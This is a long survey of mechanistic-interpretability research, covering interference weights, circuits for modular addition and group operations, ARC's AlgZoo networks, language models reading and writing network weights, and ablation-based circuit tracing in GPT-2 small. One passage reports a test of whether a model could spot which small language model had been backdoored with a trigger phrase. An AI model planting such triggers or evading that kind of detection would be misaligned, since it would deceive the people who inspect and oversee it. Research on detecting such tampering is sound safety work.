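The three-feature network only has to copy its input, so its ideal weights would be 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. In the real network, the six weights between different features are −0.5 instead of 0, because the three features share two dimensions. A researcher who knew all three features perfectly would still read these weights as inhibition between the features.

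Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They think these weights may be the main obstacle to describing a model in a way that holds for every input, and say they turned to explaining single prompts largely to avoid them. A researcher explaining one prompt can leave out every connection from an inactive feature, but a researcher describing the model for all inputs has to include those connections or justify discarding them.

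They consider two main definitions. One compares each weight with the ideal weight for the same connection, so all six weights of −0.5 are interference. The other measures how the loss changes when a weight is removed. If only one feature is ever active, removing a −0.5 weight doesn't change the loss, so the weight is irrelevant. If two are active, removing it restores one output from 0.5 to 1, so the weight is harmful.

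The note's first experiment put 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. The researchers trained two networks from different random starting points and compared their weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The two kinds were fairly easy to separate in this experiment.

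Their second experiment was closer to what they had seen in a language model. The network had to imitate a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and some interference weights were as large as useful ones. Discarding small weights would therefore remove part of the circuit and leave some of the interference. Measuring each weight's effect on the loss still works, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, so a model with 10 million features in each of two layers would have 10^14 weights between them. The researchers compared some measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target, and found them promising.

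Olah and colleagues called the note very preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in its claims. They were also not fully convinced that safety researchers could ignore interference weights, which affect a model's outputs. These weights may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks' vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

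### Every weight in a tiny language model

The toy experiments did not establish whether interference weights occur in a real language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson, shows that they do, in a one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. They left out biases and the usual rescaling steps so that they could multiply the model's weights together exactly.

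Because the MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, the researchers replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the MLP layer with sparse, more readable features. They added the transcoder's errors back separately, so the enlarged model gives the same outputs as the original. They then calculated the virtual weight between every pair of units that can interact. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are scores for the same 4,096 tokens:

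| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Present token or position to output scores | 21 million |
| Present token or position to features | 21 million |
| Features to output scores | 17 million |
| Tokens or positions moved by a head to output scores | 84 million |
| Tokens or positions moved by a head to features | 84 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, to set a head's attention | 105 million |

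There are about 331 million connections in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. In the original model, all these connections share the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. The researchers define interference weights as the connections through the stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

They measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w to the score of one token, it is:

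effectiveness = ½·w²·E[s²·p(1 − p)]

Here, s is the activation of the unit that the weight comes from, p is the probability the model gives to the token, and E is the average over the text. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight, so it is negative if the weight does harm.

Suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 1%. The weight's effectiveness is about 0.02, but it would be about 0.000002 if the token's probability were one in a million. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never plausible. At a probability of 1%, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.009 nats when the token is wrong and raises it by about 1.99 nats when the token is right. The weight helps overall if the token is right more than about 0.4% of the time.

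The paper's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict a final "E" after the token "IN". Of the weights that connect "IN" directly to the output scores, the largest favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it has very little effect because other parts of the model make "utions" so unlikely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted these weights by effectiveness, the top ones were for plausible endings in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second. This example doesn't depend on the transcoder, since both ends of the connection are tokens.

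Large weights are misleading for some features but not others. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these were helpful. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic weights down the list but left other harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones.

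A feature that fires on line breaks in code was harder to interpret from its raw weights. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but an opposite input through attention nearly cancelled them. The weight from the line-break token itself was small, and several other blank-space tokens had strong negative weights. The feature got its signal from attention to the surrounding code, while the negative weights stopped it firing on other kinds of blank space. Effectiveness highlighted these negative weights, which would be easy to overlook when looking for what excites the feature.

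Across the whole model, most weights do very little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, compared with a total loss of 3.38. Many of the weights in that 70% still help slightly, so they aren't all interference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and roughly 40% were harmful.

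In the sample, the helpful weights did about 13 times as much good in total as the harmful ones did harm. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each of the six groups the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training evidently gets the most influential connections right but leaves many slightly harmful ones in place. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the effectiveness range, so effectiveness can't be used to tell them apart there.

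Removing interference weights therefore didn't make the model small enough to read. Keeping every helpful weight would still leave tens of millions. Just 2.4% of the weights, or around 8 million, could provide about 90% of the total helpfulness, but this estimate comes from testing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. When the researchers kept only the most effective 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has, performance suffered badly.

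Turner and his co-authors doubt that ranking the weights better would help much, and blame the units they chose. Some of the transcoder's features are still polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. The model might also treat tokens in groups, such as languages or parts of speech, in which case a few connections between groups could replace a very large number between individual tokens. They have not yet found such a description, even for a one-layer model.

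## Attempts to explain very small networks completely, from 2022

Turner and his co-authors may have had difficulty partly because their model's task involved English text, and nobody can write down everything there is to learn about that. Other researchers chose tasks with exact rules, such as arithmetic, and trained networks with one layer and few parameters. If tracing circuits can explain any trained network completely, it should work on these.

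### Addition on a clock face

In 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an analysis of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the full account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It memorised those first and learned to answer the rest only much later in training.

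On a clock, the same kind of sum has 12 in place of 113: five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. Counting clockwise from the top, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the angle of 2. The network adds angles in this way, but it stores each angle as two wave values, a cosine and a sine. Two trigonometric identities give the values for the sum:

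cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network scores a possible answer with angle C by computing cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other.

With one wave, the right answer only narrowly beats its neighbours. A second hand that turns five times as fast makes the difference clearer:

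| Hours from the right answer | Slow hand | Fast hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 1 higher than the next best answer, instead of 0.13 higher. With 113 numbers, a single frequency would leave a gap of only about 0.0015. The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

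Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the embedding and could approximate 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the parts of the output that the explanation left out were, on balance, making the predictions slightly worse.

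This is much stronger evidence than the programme had for any circuit in InceptionV1, but seventy-nine neurons had no good formula, and the account described what the neurons computed without fully explaining how a sum of ReLUs produces it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addressed this last question in a related network. It showed that the MLP layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve.

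### A second algorithm for the same task

A network can also add numbers on a dial without multiplying waves. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that some transformers average the positions of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 all equal 2. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 7 o'clock, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock, directly opposite. Each answer therefore corresponds to a line through the centre. The network can recognise the line from either end by taking absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

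This "pizza" method works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial. For example, 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The network has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs. The researchers could therefore tell the two methods apart by checking whether a network's confidence depended on the distance between its inputs. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the "clock" method, those with fixed, equal attention used the pizza method, and some ran several methods in parallel.

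Both methods begin by placing the numbers on circles, so someone who found the circles and looked no further could convincingly describe the wrong algorithm. The result is also evidence against the strongest form of the universality claim, since a modest change to the architecture changed the circuit.

A similar disagreement arose over a more general task. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which any two combine to give another in the set, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that networks trained to combine a group's operations turn each one into a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the clock method combines rotations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded instead that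 neurons sort the rearrangements into blocks called cosets, such as all those that move a certain object to first place. Both papers supported their accounts with experiments on the networks.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

One way to judge these explanations is by what they let someone prove about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which requires no understanding of how it works, but a shorter proof has to use the network's structure.

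The main example was an attention-only transformer that finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, so it has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. A proof shorter than checking every input might show that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, then work out the worst case at each step. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave a higher guaranteed accuracy.

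The main obstacle was noise, meaning small errors in each table of weights that follow no pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which these errors all add up, so the accuracy it guarantees can be far below the network's real accuracy, even if the explanation is right about the main mechanism.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied this test to the dispute about groups in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They combined the two earlier accounts with structure that both had missed. For rearrangements of five objects, the resulting proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks and ran about three times faster than checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. This suggests that neither account was complete, although each had passed its authors' own tests.

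### AlgZoo and the estimate of a network's accuracy

In January 2026, amid a dispute over whether complete reverse engineering is a sensible goal, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained transformers and recurrent networks, as test cases. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

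ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the model's performance, deduced from the weights rather than measured on examples. The deduction does not have to be a formal proof. If a model chooses between ten options, 10% is already such an estimate of its accuracy, but a very crude one.

One test is whether the estimate is as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat, even though it requires no understanding of the network. If a network is right 95% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

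The other test, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. An explanation adds surprise whenever it relies on a fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise, and any accuracy it leaves unexplained adds more. Training also uses a number of bits to select the network from many possible ones. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no more than that number.

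The family that ARC studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update their hidden neurons h after each number x:

h ← ReLU(W_hh·h + W_hi·x)

A final table of weights turns the last values of h into one score for each position. ARC describes three of these networks in detail:

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built version |
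|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

### Ten parameters, then thirty-two

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. In the hand-built version, the two neurons end with the values ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 − x2), the same pair as in the absolute-difference network. The score for position 1 is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for position 2 is the reverse. On (3, 1), the neurons are 0 and 2 and the scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks position 2.

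The trained network only approximates this. There are six cases, depending on the signs and sizes of the inputs. In each, the difference between the two scores is a1·x1 − a2·x2, where a1 and a2 are positive. In four cases, ARC only had to check which of a1 and a2 was larger to know that the answer was right. In the other two, a1 and a2 have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC deduced an error rate of around 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the rate as accurately.

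The surprise totals about 40 bits. The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights was larger than 1 in absolute value, account for 14 bits. The four comparisons between a1 and a2 add another 4, and the two near-equalities add about 11 each. Training probably had to make those pairs almost equal, so ARC found it plausible that the total matched the bits used in training.

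This method amounts to checking every case. The number of cases grows exponentially with depth, and a recurrent network gets effectively deeper with each number it reads. For a much deeper network, the checks would require more bits than the weights contain, so the explanation would no longer count as understanding.

The 32-parameter network is deep enough to need a better method. Its weights have approximate symmetries, so one calculation can cover several cases. ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and so take different amounts of computation. The estimates roughly matched sampling. ARC is less sure about the surprise accounting for this network, so it claims only to understand the network "more-or-less".

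### The network with 432 parameters

For the largest of the three, ARC looked for features, as the circuits programme does. It started with two neurons, numbers 2 and 4, that barely depend on any others. Their weights are close to whole numbers:

- new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)
- new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

Neuron 7 reads from both of them: new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x). On the list 1, 4, 2, 6, these rules give:

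| Number read | N2 | N4 | N7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

N2 holds the largest number before the latest one, counting from zero. N4 is how much the latest number raised that maximum, and N7 is how far the latest number falls below it. N6 and N1 compare the latest number with the maximum of the list without the second-to-last or third-to-last number.

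Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because they identify the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 5 and 9, and the one that differs, 5, is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build its own network with 22 hidden neurons, which computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, and the analysis explains five of them. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built version. The formulas for the five are approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. Above all, ARC could not use these findings to estimate the network's accuracy well. It has made this a public challenge and says that estimating the accuracy as well as sampling does on this network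 would be a major research breakthrough.

Several readers tried to explain the network in the comments. One closely fitted the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader admitted that this was far from a complete explanation.

Another reader found that ablating almost any neuron badly damaged the accuracy, so there was no small circuit to isolate. When the reader set every input except the two largest to zero, the network was always right, which made it easier to study. The reader then found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, so its angle encodes a position. A correction about a quarter as large helps distinguish the largest number's position from the second-largest's.

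Another participant asked whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The second reader then worked out which ReLUs stay on after each large input, so that the remaining steps combine into a single linear one. But this linear step is different for each ordered pair of positions, and a list of ten has 90 such pairs. The reader had found shared patterns among them, but not yet an estimate that would meet the challenge.

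### Language models as readers of weights

If people struggle to interpret a few hundred weights, a language model might do better. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained one to predict what a small transformer would output, given only its weights and an input. Each training step used a different transformer, so the model could not memorise any of them. It reached 99.0% accuracy on new transformers after the researchers broke the calculation into steps. This shows that a language model can learn to simulate a network, but not that it can explain one.

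Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators made a bolder claim in a blog post on 2 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. They reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, could recognise from the weights alone that a network played Pong, and could write the weights of a network that plays Go. Three papers examined such claims the same month.

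Goworek, Hickey and colleagues confirmed in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that Astra could name the game each of four networks played, in 12 of 12 attempts. Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But the inputs to these networks form a grid, with separate channels for things like the player and the obstacles, so the first layer's weights are almost a picture of the game, and a person can see much the same thing in a simple heatmap.

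The researchers then trained networks on three new games to test Astra further. It recovered the layout every time, including the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game, but few of the rules. It wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and it missed that a spaceship in another game was firing the obstacles. Goworek and colleagues also tested whether it could identify which of two small language models had been tampered with. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the tampering lasted throughout training, but it never found the trigger phrase or described the resulting behaviour.

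Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on networks it could not have seen. Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, but never recognised Ms. Pac-Man. In the Atari task, the inputs were the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude identified the bytes that mattered by their large weights, then relied on its memory of published lists to work out what each byte meant.

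Recall was less helpful for identifying training data. Claude was shown the middle layers of three small language models, trained on English, romanised Japanese and Python code, and answered "English" in all 15 runs. In the same runs, it always found the model's main copying head by multiplying the heads' weights together. Elhage and colleagues had used this method for induction heads, but the prompt didn't suggest it. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that such abilities probably come from training on earlier experiments by people.

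*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) most clearly distinguishes reading a network's weights from recalling facts about a familiar dataset. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset whose ten classes have a well-known order. Claude correctly identified that the output weights separate vehicles from animals. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which leaves the computation the same. Claude still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named them by the usual order and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It also described an almost perfect classifier of satellite images as one for animal photographs, and interpreted the output for trees as "frog". These were mostly single runs, without tools, so they don't show the limit of what Claude could do.

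### Networks that someone wrote to a plan

Language models did better at writing weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that plays Breakout, and to do so in a single reply without running code. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. To check whether Astra was recalling an existing network, they also asked for networks for mirrored and upside-down boards. Those networks averaged 515, while a network written for the normal game scored almost nothing on the altered boards.

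Astra was therefore not copying weights from memory, but it may still recall the strategy they implement. Kundu found that every control network Claude wrote without feedback implemented a known textbook method. Writing weights works much less well when no short program can do the task. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit, and 96.7% for a trained network of the same size.

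Astra's Breakout network is also easy to explain. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses six of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict where it will land. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to Astra and Claude separately, with instructions not to run the network, and each translated them into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

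That is as complete an explanation of behaviour as anyone has reported for a network of this size, but the network was built from a plan. The same is true of the network in a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which published all the weights of a network its staff had built by hand. The network gives the same output for almost any text, and solvers had to find out why. It computes MD5, a well-known hash function, and compares the result with a stored value. The puzzle was hard, but its designers had made sure it had an answer. ARC's 432-parameter network is far smaller, but its weights came from training, so nobody knows whether its 11 unexplained neurons have a description much shorter than the weights themselves.

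## Tracing behaviours back through deep language models by intervention, from 2022

No one has yet fully explained ARC's network of 432 parameters, and GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million. With 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, it also has far too many paths to read one by one. Researchers tracing circuits in models like this switched from starting at the weights to starting at the output. They chose one narrow task and ran experiments to find which earlier components the output depended on.

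### Removing components and swapping their values

Ablation means switching off a component to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, but later components may depend on that output's usual value as they would on a bias. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on one other input. These two methods keep the part of the output that is the same across inputs and remove the rest.

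In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats this as the same operation as resample ablation, although patching can also restore information instead of removing it. Suppose the text is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The researcher replaces one attention head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three other people. If the score for "Mary" falls relative to the score for "John", the head carried information the model used to choose between them.

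Patching a head also changes every later component that depends on it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to isolate the direct route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the altered one, and record every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the sender's output taken from the altered sentence and every other head held at its original output. The MLP layers compute as normal. Record what now reaches the receiver.
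3. Run the original sentence once more, give this recorded input to the receiver alone, and let everything after it compute as normal.

The change in the output measures what the sender contributes to the receiver without passing through any other head.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it as a whole. Let m(M) be the full model's average score on the task. Let m(C) be the score when they ablate everything outside the circuit C, m(rest) the score when they ablate C itself, and m(∅) the score when they ablate everything. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give these formulas:

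faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose a model has two separate routes to an answer, and scores 4 with either or both of them and 0 with neither. A circuit with only one route has a faithfulness of 4/4 = 1, but its completeness is also 4/4 = 1, as bad as an empty circuit's, because the other route still produces the answer. A circuit with both routes has a faithfulness of 4/4 = 1 and a completeness of 0/4 = 0.

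### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the answer is the indirect object. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how much higher the right name scored than the repeated name. The average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

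They first used path patching to find heads that affect the output directly. Three heads near the end of the model, which the group called name movers, clearly raised the score of the right name. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that they copy what they attend to, the group passed names through their OV matrices. The same name came out among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other late heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to reduce the model's loss when it is wrong.

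The next step was to find out why the name movers choose "Mary" over "John". Path patching into their queries picked out four heads in the middle layers. These attend from the last word to the second "John", and their output steers the name movers away from that name. The group called them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the sentence. Their output carries two signals, one for the name itself and one for the position where it first appeared. By patching in signals from altered sentences, the group could reverse each one separately, and the results roughly fitted a formula:

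score difference ≈ 2.31·position + 0.99·name

Each term is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, so the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads get this information from heads acting at the second "John". Some of these attend to the first "John", and others are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John" with the help of heads that record the previous token. In this circuit, the induction heads' output marks where the repeated name first appeared, rather than predicting the next word. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output marks this position.

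| Class | Heads | Acts at | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | last word | copy the right name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | last word | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | last word | copy the right name if the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | last word | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | find the first "John" |
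| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | find the word after the first "John" |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | word after the first "John" | record that "John" came before |

To test the circuit, the group replaced the output of all other heads with averages over sentences with three different names. The score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They also tested completeness more strictly than the usual formula does, by removing the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the two scores. The gap should be small for every K. When K is the entire circuit, the gap is the numerator of the usual formula. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the group could not explain them.

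The circuit led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

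Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called this "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". But its units are whole attention heads, each with about 200,000 weights, so the explanation is much coarser than that of InceptionV1's curve detectors. It also doesn't explain any neurons, and the group left every MLP layer running in its main tests. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task, so the neurons do something essential that the circuit leaves out.

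### Automated search, and a model with 70 billion parameters

Finding such a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that automates the search. As Miller and colleagues describe it, ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one connection between components at a time. If ablating a connection changes the model's predicted probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves it out permanently. Testing connections instead of whole paths makes the search feasible, but the model has to run again for every connection.

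ACDC can miss duplicate routes. In the example with two routes, it can remove the first one it tests, because the second still gives the full score. It must then keep the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete. The order of testing determines which route it contains.

Later methods are faster. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once by multiplying the change in each activation by a gradient, and Edge Pruning trains an adjustable gate on each connection. Most methods still search from scratch for each model and task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tries to learn from circuits found in other cases, and its preliminary results are competitive with searching each case separately. All these methods return a set of components or connections, and researchers still have to work out what each one does, as Wang and colleagues did with separate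 experiments for each class of heads.

Also in 2023, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether circuit analysis would work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by studying how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching worked at this size and led them to a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that determine the output. It was harder to explain what these components do. Some heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "third item", but this only partly explained their behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random labels.

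The study therefore gave some support to Olah's hope that the approach could extend to large models, at least for finding the components that matter. Later work suggests that the difficulty of tracing circuits doesn't depend only on a model's size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit, including the indirect-object circuit, in six models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. A model's architecture predicted the shape of its circuits more reliably than its size did. The largest of these models is only a tenth the size of Chinchilla. Arora and colleagues have also traced circuits made up of individual neurons in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

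### Components that compensate for missing ones

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%. Eight heads that had contributed little before now helped make up for the loss, and one of the negative name movers began to favour the right name. This ablation alone therefore greatly understates how much the name movers normally contribute.

Path patching to the output avoids this mistake because it holds all the other heads fixed, so none of them can compensate. For the same reason, it can't reveal the backup heads, which do little until the name movers are removed. Whether the backup heads belong in the circuit depends on whether researchers want to explain only how GPT-2 small normally chooses a name, or also how it would behave without the name movers.

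Wang and colleagues guessed that this backup came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported a similar effect in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. When they ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

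Compensation is one example of a broader problem with testing components one at a time. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* shows that the effect of intervening on one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same component, so the effects of separate ablations don't always add up to the effect of doing them together.

### Scores that change with the ablation method

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they ablated components or connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated every token position or only some.

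The indirect-object circuit's score of 87% depends heavily on these choices. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This worried them because this test was the closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered the scores, as did ablating every token position.

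The result even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's score difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.05, or 122%. Averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 100% and 1,000%, gives 550%. In the real data, some sentences had scores of tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many single sentences.

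Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example where two methods give conflicting results. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on these neurons being on, but there was no sign that they carry information about a particular country, which the comparison with random neurons would not have revealed.

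Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task is being studied. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, and mean ablation, which leaves the signal for "some name" in place, if they want to study only how the model chooses between the names.

They illustrated this with small transformers whose weights came from known programs. One calculates the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection seems necessary, while resample ablation leaves it unchanged, so the connection seems irrelevant. Conmy and colleagues had scored ACDC and two other search methods against a circuit defined by zero ablation, although all three methods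 searched with resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods found the right circuit.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

An ablation test can show that a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, but other circuits may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such circuits in networks small enough to check every subgraph. For one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive "or", they tested each subgraph by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the subgraph still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly.

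They then tried to describe each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as "and" and "or". On average, about 536 different descriptions fit a single circuit's activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

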